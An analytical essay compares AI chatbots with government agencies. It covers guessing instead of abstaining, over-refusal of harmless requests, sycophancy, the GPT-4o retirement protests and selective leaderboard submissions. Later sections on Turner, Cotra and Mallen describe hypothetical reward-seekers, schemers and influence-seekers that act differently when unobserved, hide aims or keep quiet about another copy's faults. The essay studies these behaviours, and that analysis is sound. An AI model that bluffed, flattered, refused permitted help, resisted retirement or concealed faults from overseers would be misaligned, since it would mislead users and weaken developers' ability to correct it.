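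Some errors of this kind come from learning to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern. They argue that such errors survive later training, when a model could learn to say "I don't know", because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

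Suppose a model is 50% confident. Under that scoring, a guess earns 0.5 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even at 1% confidence, the guess is worth more. If an error instead costs 3 points, the same guess earns

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1

and the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

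The regulator's problem has the same form. If success gains G and failure costs L, acting is better than doing nothing when

probability of success > L / (G + L)

The regulator who gains 10 for being right and loses 40 for being wrong has a confidence threshold of 80%. A model taking an ordinary test loses nothing for a wrong answer, so L and the threshold are both zero. The difference between a cautious official and a bluffing chatbot may therefore come more from how people score their mistakes than from their characters.

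Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, another model grades answers on a scale, and it may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes a made-up claim. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. Human raters may also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

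Kalai and colleagues prove what scoring rewards, but they did not change the scoring and retrain a model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment close to that. Its reward gave full marks to a response that was correct or openly expressed uncertainty, and nothing to a wrong one. Before this training, Qwen3 8B rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and got only 22.3% of its attempts right. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got 40.2% of its attempts right, or roughly 18 correct answers, 27 wrong ones and 55 abstentions per hundred questions.

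The model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, though it also lost some correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled this trade-off. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. So models can learn to hedge much as agencies do, and much of their bluffing reflects what developers choose to reward.

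### Refusing harmless requests

The comparison fits better when a chatbot refuses to help someone who meant no harm, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, most people who ask how much paracetamol is dangerous are worried about a dose they or a child have taken, but a few may intend to hurt themselves.

Suppose 90% of askers have a harmless reason, a helpful answer earns 1 point, and a harmful one loses 19 (these numbers are invented). Answering is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, and refusing is worth 0. Training would teach the model to refuse, turning away nine people with harmless reasons for each person who might misuse the answer. If a harmful answer lost only 5 points, answering would be worth 0.4 and the model would help.

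Miller complained that approving a harmful drug can end a career at the FDA, while holding back a good one goes unnoticed. AI developers face a similar imbalance. A chatbot's dangerous answer can end up in a newspaper, but when a chatbot doesn't answer a parent's question about paracetamol, the parent looks elsewhere and the developer may never learn what happened.

Caution may be right here, as it may be with drug delays. If the answer could contribute to a death, a large penalty reflects that harm and not only the publicity. Refusal becomes excessive when the penalty is too large for the danger, or when the score leaves out what happens to people who needed help. A model that could ask a question first would often do better than one that had to either answer or refuse. Like a regulator's extra study, the question gathers information before the decision, although a user can lie in reply.

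Pressure from users can limit this caution, much as organised patients have pushed the FDA to approve drugs faster. If bad ratings took 1.5 points off the score for every refusal of a harmless request, refusing would score −0.9 × 1.5 = −1.35 on average in the example, and answering would score higher. Whether the model learns to answer or refuse depends on whose complaints enter the score and how heavily they count.

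The reputation being protected may be the developer's. A company that fears bad press has an agency's reasons for caution, and it can train a model to be cautious by penalising risky answers, even though the model has no reputation of its own to lose. The chatbot would then act like an agency because a company with similar concerns had trained it.

This argument shows how over-refusal could arise, but not how common it is in current models. The abstention experiments are good evidence that changing the reward changes how cautious a model is, but they used factual questions, and saying "I don't know" is not the same as declining to help. A simpler possible cause of over-refusal is that the model has seen many refusals of requests containing words such as "kill", so it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, which is harmless. To separate the two explanations, researchers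 could raise the penalty for harmful answers and see whether refusals increase mostly on requests that might be harmful or on any request containing an alarming word.

### Why a model's record counts for so little

In the usual form of preference training, the reward model's score does not depend on what the model told other people, or the same person last month, and raters seldom compare the responses they have seen. If a user says "I don't think so" and the model apologises, a rater who cannot check the original answer may see the apology only as polite.

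Suppose a gracious but mistaken concession gains 0.5 points of approval immediately but loses 3 points if someone later discovers the mistake. The concession raises expected approval as long as the chance of discovery is below one in six. For an agency whose decisions stay in public files, the chance may be much higher. In ordinary preference training, the chance of losing the 3 points is close to zero, because if the user discovers the mistake a week later, the rating is already in the training data.

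Within one conversation the incentives are a little different, because the model's earlier answers are part of the prompt and a rater can see a contradiction. Models may stick to their first answers partly for this reason, or because they imitate people, who also tend to repeat themselves. But even long tests cover little time by an agency's standards. *SPINE* (2026), which tailors each new challenge to the model's last reply, runs for at most 25 turns.

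Persistent memory could let users catch a model contradicting its earlier advice. But in the memory experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, nobody penalised the models for contradicting themselves. A model could develop something like an agency's concern for its record only if the feedback also penalised inconsistency. It might then defend earlier bad advice, as an agency might, because admitting the mistake would lower its score.

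Rating a model on long-run outcomes, such as whether a user's shop survived, should reward it for correcting its earlier mistakes as soon as it noticed them. It would also give the model more reason to hedge and to ask about the rent before praising a business plan. Researchers have tried training models on delayed feedback to reduce approval-seeking, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether delayed feedback, or a penalty for contradicting stored advice, makes a model protect its own record. Researchers could test the penalty by training two copies of a model on the same ratings, penalising only one for contradicting its stored advice, and then planting the same mistake in both memories to see which copy defends it.

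## Can popularity shield a model from correction, as it shields an agency?

A good reputation can free a government agency from the politicians who are supposed to control it. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter compared several parts of the US government in the decades around 1900. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built support among groups that cut across party lines, and used it to win programmes that elected officials had not imagined and did not at first want. The Reclamation Service, which built dams and canals to irrigate the West, never built such support, and in 1914 Congress took tighter control of its spending.

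More recently, Jason MacDonald and William Franko found that Congress placed fewer limits on agencies that had earned good grades for their management. This fits Carpenter's theory, but Congress may have noticed which agencies were well run, regardless of their reputation with others.

### How admirers protect an agency

Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, ask how this freedom harms a democracy. Politicians can control an agency in advance, by writing procedures into the law, or afterwards, through monitoring and sanctions. A strong reputation weakens both kinds of control. An agency can gather supporters from outside the coalition that passed the law and use them to press politicians to change what they ask of the agency.

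A politician who punishes an admired agency can also expect its admirers to turn on her. She has less to gain too, because legislators mostly investigate when voters or interest groups complain, and satisfied audiences rarely do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fixing a fault would earn her 3 points of support but take time and staff worth 1 point, for a net gain of 2. If the agency's admirers would withdraw 4 points of support in response, she would lose 2 overall, so she leaves the fault alone even though it does just as much harm.

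The risk is greatest when the reputation is undeserved, because an agency that nobody checks can keep such a reputation for longer. Before the financial crisis of 2008, governments and foreign regulators admired Britain's Financial Services Authority for its "light touch" with banks. The crisis showed that the regulator had badly underestimated the risks banks were taking, and the government later abolished it.

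Bertelli and Busuioc also cite Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA, which sends its riskiest drugs to public advisory committees. Those drugs are more likely than others to cause safety problems later, yet the FDA is less likely to face a congressional hearing when it has consulted a committee. Consultation may shield the agency from deserved criticism, but Congress may be right to treat an agency more gently for taking advice in public.

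They accept that reputation can improve policy, and that an agency's supporters can even serve democracy if they are representative of the public. They worry about a small or unusual audience overriding the people voters elected. Their article is a theoretical argument with examples, so it does not show how often this happens.

Patrick Roberts, who studied the Federal Emergency Management Agency, objects that reputation is a weak and unstable basis for autonomy. The agency won wide praise for its handling of disasters in the 1990s. In 2003 the government folded it into the new Department of Homeland Security, and two years later Hurricane Katrina ruined its reputation. But a reputation that can collapse in a week may still protect an agency from correction for years before it does, as it did for Britain's bank regulator.

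### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, and users protested both times. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). When an account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and seven other models. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that users had no transition period. Their old conversations now opened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

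The removal was only partly a correction. OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing between models with confusing names. But about a week earlier, it had admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it later described GPT-5 as an improvement on this. The April 2025 rollback was more clearly a correction, and OpenAI carried it out within days.

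*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion. Lai also found that posts complaining about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights, and argues that this turned private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger in public.

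OpenAI gave in within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. He later conceded that OpenAI had botched the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

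The company still changed what users got when they chose GPT-4o. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI could therefore keep GPT-4o available without using it for the conversations that worried the company most.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

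Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. This time, OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Four days later it also removed the API version that had tracked the model in ChatGPT, though an older version from November 2024 remained available.

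### What the campaign achieved

The protests won paying users about six more months with GPT-4o, and 15 days' notice instead of none. The protests may also have had a longer effect, since OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-4o's successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as GPT-5.1's last day in ChatGPT, but a manner that users like can pass from one model to the next even if each is soon retired. If GPT-4o's warmth came with flattery, a developer that copied the warmth might copy some of the flattery too. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it checked for this.

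A larger protest failed in February after a smaller one had succeeded in August. OpenAI's explanation is that few people still used the model. By the politician's calculation, its admirers could now do the company much less harm. That is plausible, but the 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after August, so if the total includes them, the figure understates the model's popularity among people who had the option. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000.

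OpenAI also controlled much of what determined how many people used GPT-4o. It had made another model the default, limited GPT-4o to paying customers and moved some conversations to other models. A government could likewise close most of a post office's counters, then cite the drop in customers as a reason to close the rest.

GPT-4o never gained autonomy in Carpenter's sense. The Post Office used its supporters to win new programmes, whereas GPT-4o got no new powers and no say in how OpenAI used it. Its popularity delayed its removal, which is closer to the protection that Bertelli and Busuioc describe. OpenAI could still change the model's instructions, send a conversation to another model or retrain it without its cooperation.

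Their concern about unrepresentative audiences applies here too. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, by 6,270 accounts, or about ten each. People who preferred GPT-5, or whom GPT-4o had harmed, had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts are evidence of what the campaigners wanted rather than what most users wanted.

Many campaigners wanted more than the model's return. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and 46% asked it to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. About 21% asked it to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, such as the switching of conversations or new safety restrictions. This last group comes closest to an audience defending a model against correction, though some of the changes may have been mistakes. The percentages are provisional because Wu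 used a language model to sort the posts and had not yet tested how reliably it classified demands.

### The company's reputation

OpenAI received the subscription revenue, had its name on the website, and employed staff whose careers might depend on the product's success. GPT-4o itself had no salary or budget to protect. In this respect the company resembles an agency more closely than the model does, and its audiences are users, investors, journalists and governments.

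OpenAI was also the model's overseer, which makes the protection different from an agency's. A member of Congress may get some credit for a popular agency, but an AI company collects monthly fees from people who like its model, so it has a financial reason to leave alone a fault that users like, even if nobody is organising a protest. It also has reasons to correct the fault, including lawsuits, regulation and its employees' consciences.

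The company's interest affects the model partly through measurements of what users like and how often they return. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong defended tracking whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. People return to useful products, but they may also return to one that tells them they were right about a quarrel, as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they would.

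The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement in OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, this training made GPT-4o more appealing without making it much more capable in those subjects.

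OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after the trouble with GPT-4o. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, its head of product declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The report also said that GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally. In an article reposted by Low (2025), the Journal quoted a memo from later that year in which Altman told staff to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These reports describe the company's aims, but not how much any later model changed as a result.

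### Choosing a model by its score

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to prefer models that people like, because a high rank brings press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed some developers to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions in the main Arena in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

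Choosing the best result inflates a score even when the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on which voters and questions a model happens to get. If N identical versions have the same true score, and the random errors in their measured scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = true score + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If σ is 10 points, a developer that enters ten identical versions can expect the best to score about 15 points too high, and one that enters 27 can expect about 20.

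Singh and colleagues tested this on the real Arena by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, with four models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. On the Arena's scale, a 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of votes, so a slight preference among voters can move a model several places.

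When the tested versions are identical, choosing the higher score misleads the public about the model but doesn't change what users get. When the versions differ, the developer may choose the one whose style voters like best. That could mean clearer answers, or more of the flattery that Arena voters sometimes rewarded in the data Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied.

Developers can also train directly on data from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Similarly, an agency that rehearsed with a committee's old questions might perform better at the next hearing without running its programmes any better.

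The researchers could not see the private versions' final scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Their estimates from simulation are also inconsistent. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Many of the researchers, as they acknowledge, worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the paper when it came out. The experiment with identical models is still good evidence that publishing only the best score is misleading.

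### One name, many models

Carpenter and Krause observe that audiences see an agency as more unified than it is. People talk about what "the FDA" thinks of a drug, although its statisticians and doctors may have argued about it for months. A brand name similarly makes a product look like one thing, but the name "GPT-4o" referred to several.

OpenAI updated the model repeatedly without renaming it, and withdrew one update. After September 2025, a person who selected GPT-4o might get some replies from another model. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to release that month's improvements to developers as a fixed, dated version, but Wu reports that it had still not done so in 2026. People who wanted GPT-4o back might therefore have been missing different versions, or one that was no longer available anywhere. Similarly, Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version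 on the Arena leaderboard was the one developers could use.

Even a single version of a model is used in millions of separate conversations, and each user sees only their own. Suppose one conversation in 10,000, at random, goes badly wrong. Someone who has had 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never having seen a failure, and can then honestly say that the model has always been helpful. At the same failure rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures daily.

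If a model's failures mainly affect vulnerable people, most users will see even fewer failures. If the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had a public reputation, it would come mostly from the 98% of users who got appropriate advice. Those users would have no reason to doubt the chatbot, and some might sincerely defend it if a developer that had seen the other conversations tried to correct it.

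### Who builds the coalition?

The greatest difference between the two cases is that agency officials build their coalition on purpose. The postal officials Carpenter studied lobbied for the programmes they wanted. In Bertelli and Busuioc's account, an agency tells politicians that only it can deliver something they need, and tells its supporters that it is looking after their interests. Officials can choose which groups to court and change their approach if it fails.

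The GPT-4o case can be explained without assuming that the model did any of this. OpenAI trained it towards responses that people preferred, and some users came to rely on it for work or company. When OpenAI took it away, these users found each other through a hashtag and complained to the company, which wanted to keep them as customers and decided how to respond.

A popular model could gain defenders without aiming at its own continued deployment, though some researchers worry that a model might one day have that aim. To find out whether GPT-4o sought defenders, researchers would need its private conversations from before and after users began telling it about its planned retirement. They could then check whether it urged people to protest without being asked, and whether it did so more often than when users told it that another model was being retired. Anything it wrote about its retirement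 on request, such as the eulogy OpenAI asked it to write for itself at the launch of GPT-5, would be poor evidence.

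## Does a system trained for approval want approval?

Officials say they care what people think of them. Watching a chatbot flatter people can't show whether it cares too, because a model that wanted approval and one that merely had flattering habits would behave the same way in front of the same raters.

Here, a model wants approval if it chooses answers because it expects them to win approval, and would choose differently if it expected other answers to win approval instead. It doesn't have to feel anything. Suppose ratings have taught a chatbot to praise people's business plans. We could convince it that nobody will rate its next answer, or tell it that raters now prefer blunt criticism, and see whether it still praises the plans. The main explanations of its flattery lead to different predictions about these tests.

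| Explanation | Nobody will rate the answer | Raters now prefer criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Habit: training strengthened flattering responses | Praises the plan as before | Praises the plan until further training changes the habit |
| Goal: the model tries to score well | May stop, unless it always acts as though someone is scoring | Criticises the plan straight away |
| Imitation: the model writes as a people-pleaser would | Praises the plan if such a person would | Criticises the plan if such a person would adapt |
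| Pride: the model has something like a human wish to be admired | Does what the people it admires would approve of | Changes only if it admires the new raters |

### Habits without an aim

Reward is only a number used in training, though the word suggests something pleasant that a model receives and would like more of. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" instead. Turner imagines someone training an AI to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the AI's network is processing rubbish, bins and movements, so the resulting update strengthens the computations that connect them. If the AI later learns about the button, nothing in its training gives it a reason to press the button.

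A chatbot that calls a plan for a doomed shop exciting may be in the same position. As it writes, its network processes the plan, the user's hopeful tone and the usual phrases of encouragement. During training, a high rating strengthens the link between hopeful tone and encouragement, and the network need not process anything about the rater for this to happen.

Training selects models for earning high rewards, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean the surviving models will be the ones that try to earn them. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce creatures that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object it meets in training. Training then favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

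The earlier formula for optimisation shows why, if we imagine it choosing among whole ways of producing responses instead of single responses. For any two of them, A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is now the average score. If A is a wish for approval, B is a set of flattering habits, and both give the same answers in training, their scores are equal and the odds never move, however large β becomes. The result then depends on which of the two the network was likelier to learn in the first place. Real training adjusts a single network little by little and doesn't pick from a menu, but it too can only respond to what the model does.

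Seeking approval also differs from seeking reward. A high score usually goes with a pleased user, so a model could come to aim at pleasing users and be indifferent to its score. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For a chatbot, that might mean choosing an answer that gets full marks but doesn't please the user over one that delights the user but scores nothing. Turner expects trained agents to pursue something that has accompanied reward, such as tidied rubbish, before they pursue reward itself, if they ever do.

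Eric Drexler had earlier made a similar case based on how engineers use rewards. The training system issues rewards and does not receive them. It also pools the experience of many copies running in parallel, so no copy learns simply from its own rewards. When engineers train one agent on several Atari games, they rescale the scores because a point means something different in each game. Engineers adjust these signals for convenience, so the signals are a poor guide to anything the agent values.

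Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include the usual algorithms for RLHF, but he says he has not tried to analyse what pretraining on language changes. That gap matters for chatbots because if an agent is already thinking about reward when it earns some, the update can strengthen those thoughts. Language models learn from text that includes plenty about raters, reward models and leaderboards, so a model may be able to think about its score before it has ever received one.

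*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises another objection, based on meta-learning, in which training produces a model that can learn during a task. Suppose a model plays hundreds of unfamiliar games and can see its running score. Habits that suit one game fail in the next, so training favours a general procedure of trying things and repeating whatever raises the score. That model pursues reward, even though each update only strengthened whatever had worked. A chatbot doesn't normally see its score, but it can see whether the user seems pleased. Training over many varied conversations might therefore produce a model that works out what a particular user likes and gives them more of it.

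### Firms, dogs and agencies

Economists have had a similar debate about firms and profit. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets keep the firms that make profits and remove those that make losses, whatever their owners were trying to do. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) introduces the idea with his example of drivers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the drivers stranded there fill up and set off again, so the traffic shifts to that road even though nobody has changed route.

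If raters' tastes changed, a chatbot with a habit of flattery would likewise go on flattering until a new round of training favoured different answers. Alchian said that economists did not need to know firms' motives to predict which firms would survive. He did not say that motives were absent.

AI risk researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers amounts to natural selection and will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry (2026) summarises their view in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, saying that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals, since people decide which systems "reproduce" and choose friendly, obedient and even obsequious ones. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) also compares AI development to breeding and adds that training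 does not optimise for a system's own survival. Drexler still expects harm from systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want. Animals bred to please people can do so without knowing that they were selected for it.

Selection among government agencies carries so little information that it could hardly produce a habit as specific as asking for one more drug trial. Legislatures may cut funding to agencies that people dislike, leaving survivors that only appear to care about their reputations. But a decision to keep or abolish an agency conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and governments rarely make one. Choosing the best of 27 versions of a chatbot, as many as Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, conveys at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. A set of 100,000 comparisons between responses can convey up to 100,000 bits, so ratings can shape a model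 in far more detail than the choice of which version to release.

Selection inside an agency is more plausible, because managers make many decisions about whom to promote. But the economist Sidney Winter objected to Alchian that there must also be a way to pass success on. If a firm does well without knowing why, its rivals can't learn what to copy. Agencies have the same problem, since a new recruit does not inherit the judgement of the person who retired. Training a model avoids this problem because every copy uses the updated weights.

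Agencies also adapt too fast for selection alone to explain their behavior. During the glyphosate dispute, the European Chemicals Agency published more without first having to replace its staff. Its officials noticed what the audience wanted and responded. If a chatbot similarly adjusted its answers when told that raters' tastes had changed, habits alone would not explain it.

### Models that aim at the score

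Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from AI, has compared an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they come across. A "sycophant" does whatever pleases the child now, while a "schemer" pleases the child to get control of the company for its own purposes. Joe Carlsmith later drew a similar distinction between models that would value reward for its own sake and models that would seek it as a means to something else.

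In January 2026, Alex Mallen widened the category in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. The term comes from biology, and a fitness-seeker is a model that aims at being selected, or at something that leads almost directly to selection. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score, such as one conversation. Another kind wants the best return on each single action. In the usual notation, the return on the action at time t is

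Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. Suppose a chatbot can ask about the rent before it writes a business plan. The question annoys the user and earns −1, but the better plan that follows earns 3. With γ at 0.9, the return on asking is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. If writing a plan without asking would earn only 1, even a model that cared about nothing except its current action would ask.

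A model might seek reward only for its current action or for all its actions together. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task, and then both kinds of model behave alike. They can differ when separate actions earn separate rewards. A model that cared only about its current action would accept a lower score for an earlier action if that raised the score for the current one, much as a new agency director might blame a predecessor to get through a hearing.

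Mallen's "deployment influence seeker" aims to be the model used after release, and will give up reward to get there. Its motive is closest to a careerist's. A careerist official would pass up the applause for a popular decision if announcing it were certain to lead to dismissal the next month, while an official who wanted only applause would announce it anyway.

Mallen describes an "honest test" to distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers. Developers put a model in an isolated computer system and truthfully offer it complete control over its own training there. A pure reward-seeker sets its score to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then decide not to release it, while an influence-seeker behaves well. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model may reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Good behaviour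 could therefore come from a harmless model, a suspicious reward-seeker or an influence-seeker.

A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker might also behave differently if a developer asked a model to check the work of another copy of itself. A reward-seeker would normally report a fault, because reporting earns a good score and it has no stake in the other copy's fate. An influence-seeker might keep quiet, since the report could lead the developer to withdraw both copies. Officials protecting their agency's reputation might likewise keep quiet about a colleague's mistake.

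Mallen also mentions a model that wants above all for things to look good to the developer, so that the developer never notices anything they would want to fix. This resembles an agency avoiding blame more than one seeking praise.

Schemers also want to be deployed, but as a means to some further aim, much as Carpenter's officials want authority for the sake of public health. Wanting something as a means to a further aim isn't sinister in itself. The danger with a model is that the aim could be anything, and the model would have a reason to hide it.

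Mallen distinguishes two ways a score-seeking model might behave when it thinks its answer probably won't be scored. Suppose flattery is worth 1 to the model if the answer is scored, candour is worth 0.3 because it satisfies some other motive, and the model thinks there is a 10% chance of being scored. If it multiplies the value of flattery by that chance, flattery is worth only 0.1, so it will be candid. But if it always acts as if it is in training, flattery is still worth 1, so it will flatter.

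Training gives some support to always acting as though someone is scoring, because a model that stopped seeking approval whenever it wrongly thought it was unobserved would lose points. This pressure may be weak, though, because a model that is never very sure during training that it has been released would never stop, and so would never be penalized for stopping. It would also be hard to tell a model that always acts as though it is being scored from one with fixed habits just by removing the rater.

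All these types are idealised, and Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. He expects real motives to be mixed.

### One goal or many habits?

A set of separate habits could score as well as any of these goals. A chatbot might have one habit of praising plans, another of apologising when challenged and another of padding its essays. Mallen's argument for expecting a single goal is that every task in training can strengthen it, whereas each habit is strengthened only by its own kind of task. A goal also helps with unfamiliar tasks that no habit covers, because a model that wants to score well can act on that wish immediately if it knows what would score well there.

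A model that wants approval still needs to know how to get it. Suppose twenty habits, each suited to a different situation, would be enough to score well in training. The goal of seeking approval can replace them only if the model also knows what wins approval in each situation. That knowledge may take up as much of the network as the habits would, in which case the goal is an extra thing to learn.

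This objection is somewhat weaker for a language model, because predicting human text already requires knowing a good deal about what people like. A goal of winning approval could use that knowledge without the model having to learn it separately, but the knowledge would also make the habits easier to learn. Which of the two develops then depends largely on how varied the training is. If a developer uses only a few kinds of reward, a few habits or narrow aims may be enough to earn them, and nothing pushes the model towards a general aim.

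Some evidence suggests that a model can have different motives in different situations. Anthropic researchers found that a model which exploited flaws in its scoring on programming tasks could still behave well in ordinary conversation. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot encouraged some users but not others. Both results fit this view, but a model that pursued its score everywhere might behave the same way, exploiting only the scoring it could fool.

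### Imitating people who please

Some of the text a language model learns from was written by people trying to please others, such as waiters, job applicants, press officers and nervous friends, so the model could learn to please people without any ratings. Drexler calls this route the "mimicry channel". Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to professors, which gives the idea some support. Drexler argues that patterns learned this way depend on context and are easier to change than a drive that organises everything an animal does.

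Imitation makes it harder to interpret a test in which the audience's tastes change. A people-pleaser who hears that his boss now values frankness becomes frank, and a model that had learned to write like him might switch from praise to criticism as quickly as one pursuing a score. Changing the character the model plays, as well as the audience, would help distinguish the two explanations. If a chatbot stopped flattering when asked to write as a grumpy bank manager, even though it knew that flattery would still score better, imitation would explain the change better than a goal of scoring well.

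Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of what drives sycophancy. The direction that Yang and colleagues extracted shows that a model can represent agreement with the user, but not that it represents approval. Similarly, an official's notes might show which committee members he agreed with without showing whether he wanted them to like him.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each behavior without changing the others. If a single wish for approval produced both the sycophantic agreement and the praise, we might expect them to rise and fall together. Their independence is easier to explain by separate habits or imitation. This evidence isn't decisive, because a person with a single wish to please can have separate skills for flattering and giving in, and could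 lose one skill without losing the wish.

The evidence on backing down is mixed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no usable linear direction for capitulation in the two models it tested, while *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* found one in larger models. Capitulation may have a clearer internal structure in larger models, which would make it easier to study. But even a model with a clear mechanism for giving way could be doing so out of habit, without wanting approval.

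### Pride when nobody is watching

People take trouble over things that nobody will notice. A drug reviewer may check a footnote that no colleague will read, and feel pleased to be someone who checks footnotes. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, tries to explain this in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He proposes that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when someone we like or admire is paying attention to us and seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased.

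In Byrnes's account, people also get a weaker version of this reward when they imagine how a respected colleague would react, and he thinks most people do this constantly without noticing. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car gets an immediate reward, because they feel proud of saving. Over time, we come to see the desires our friends and heroes would admire as part of our real selves, and the rest as mere urges.

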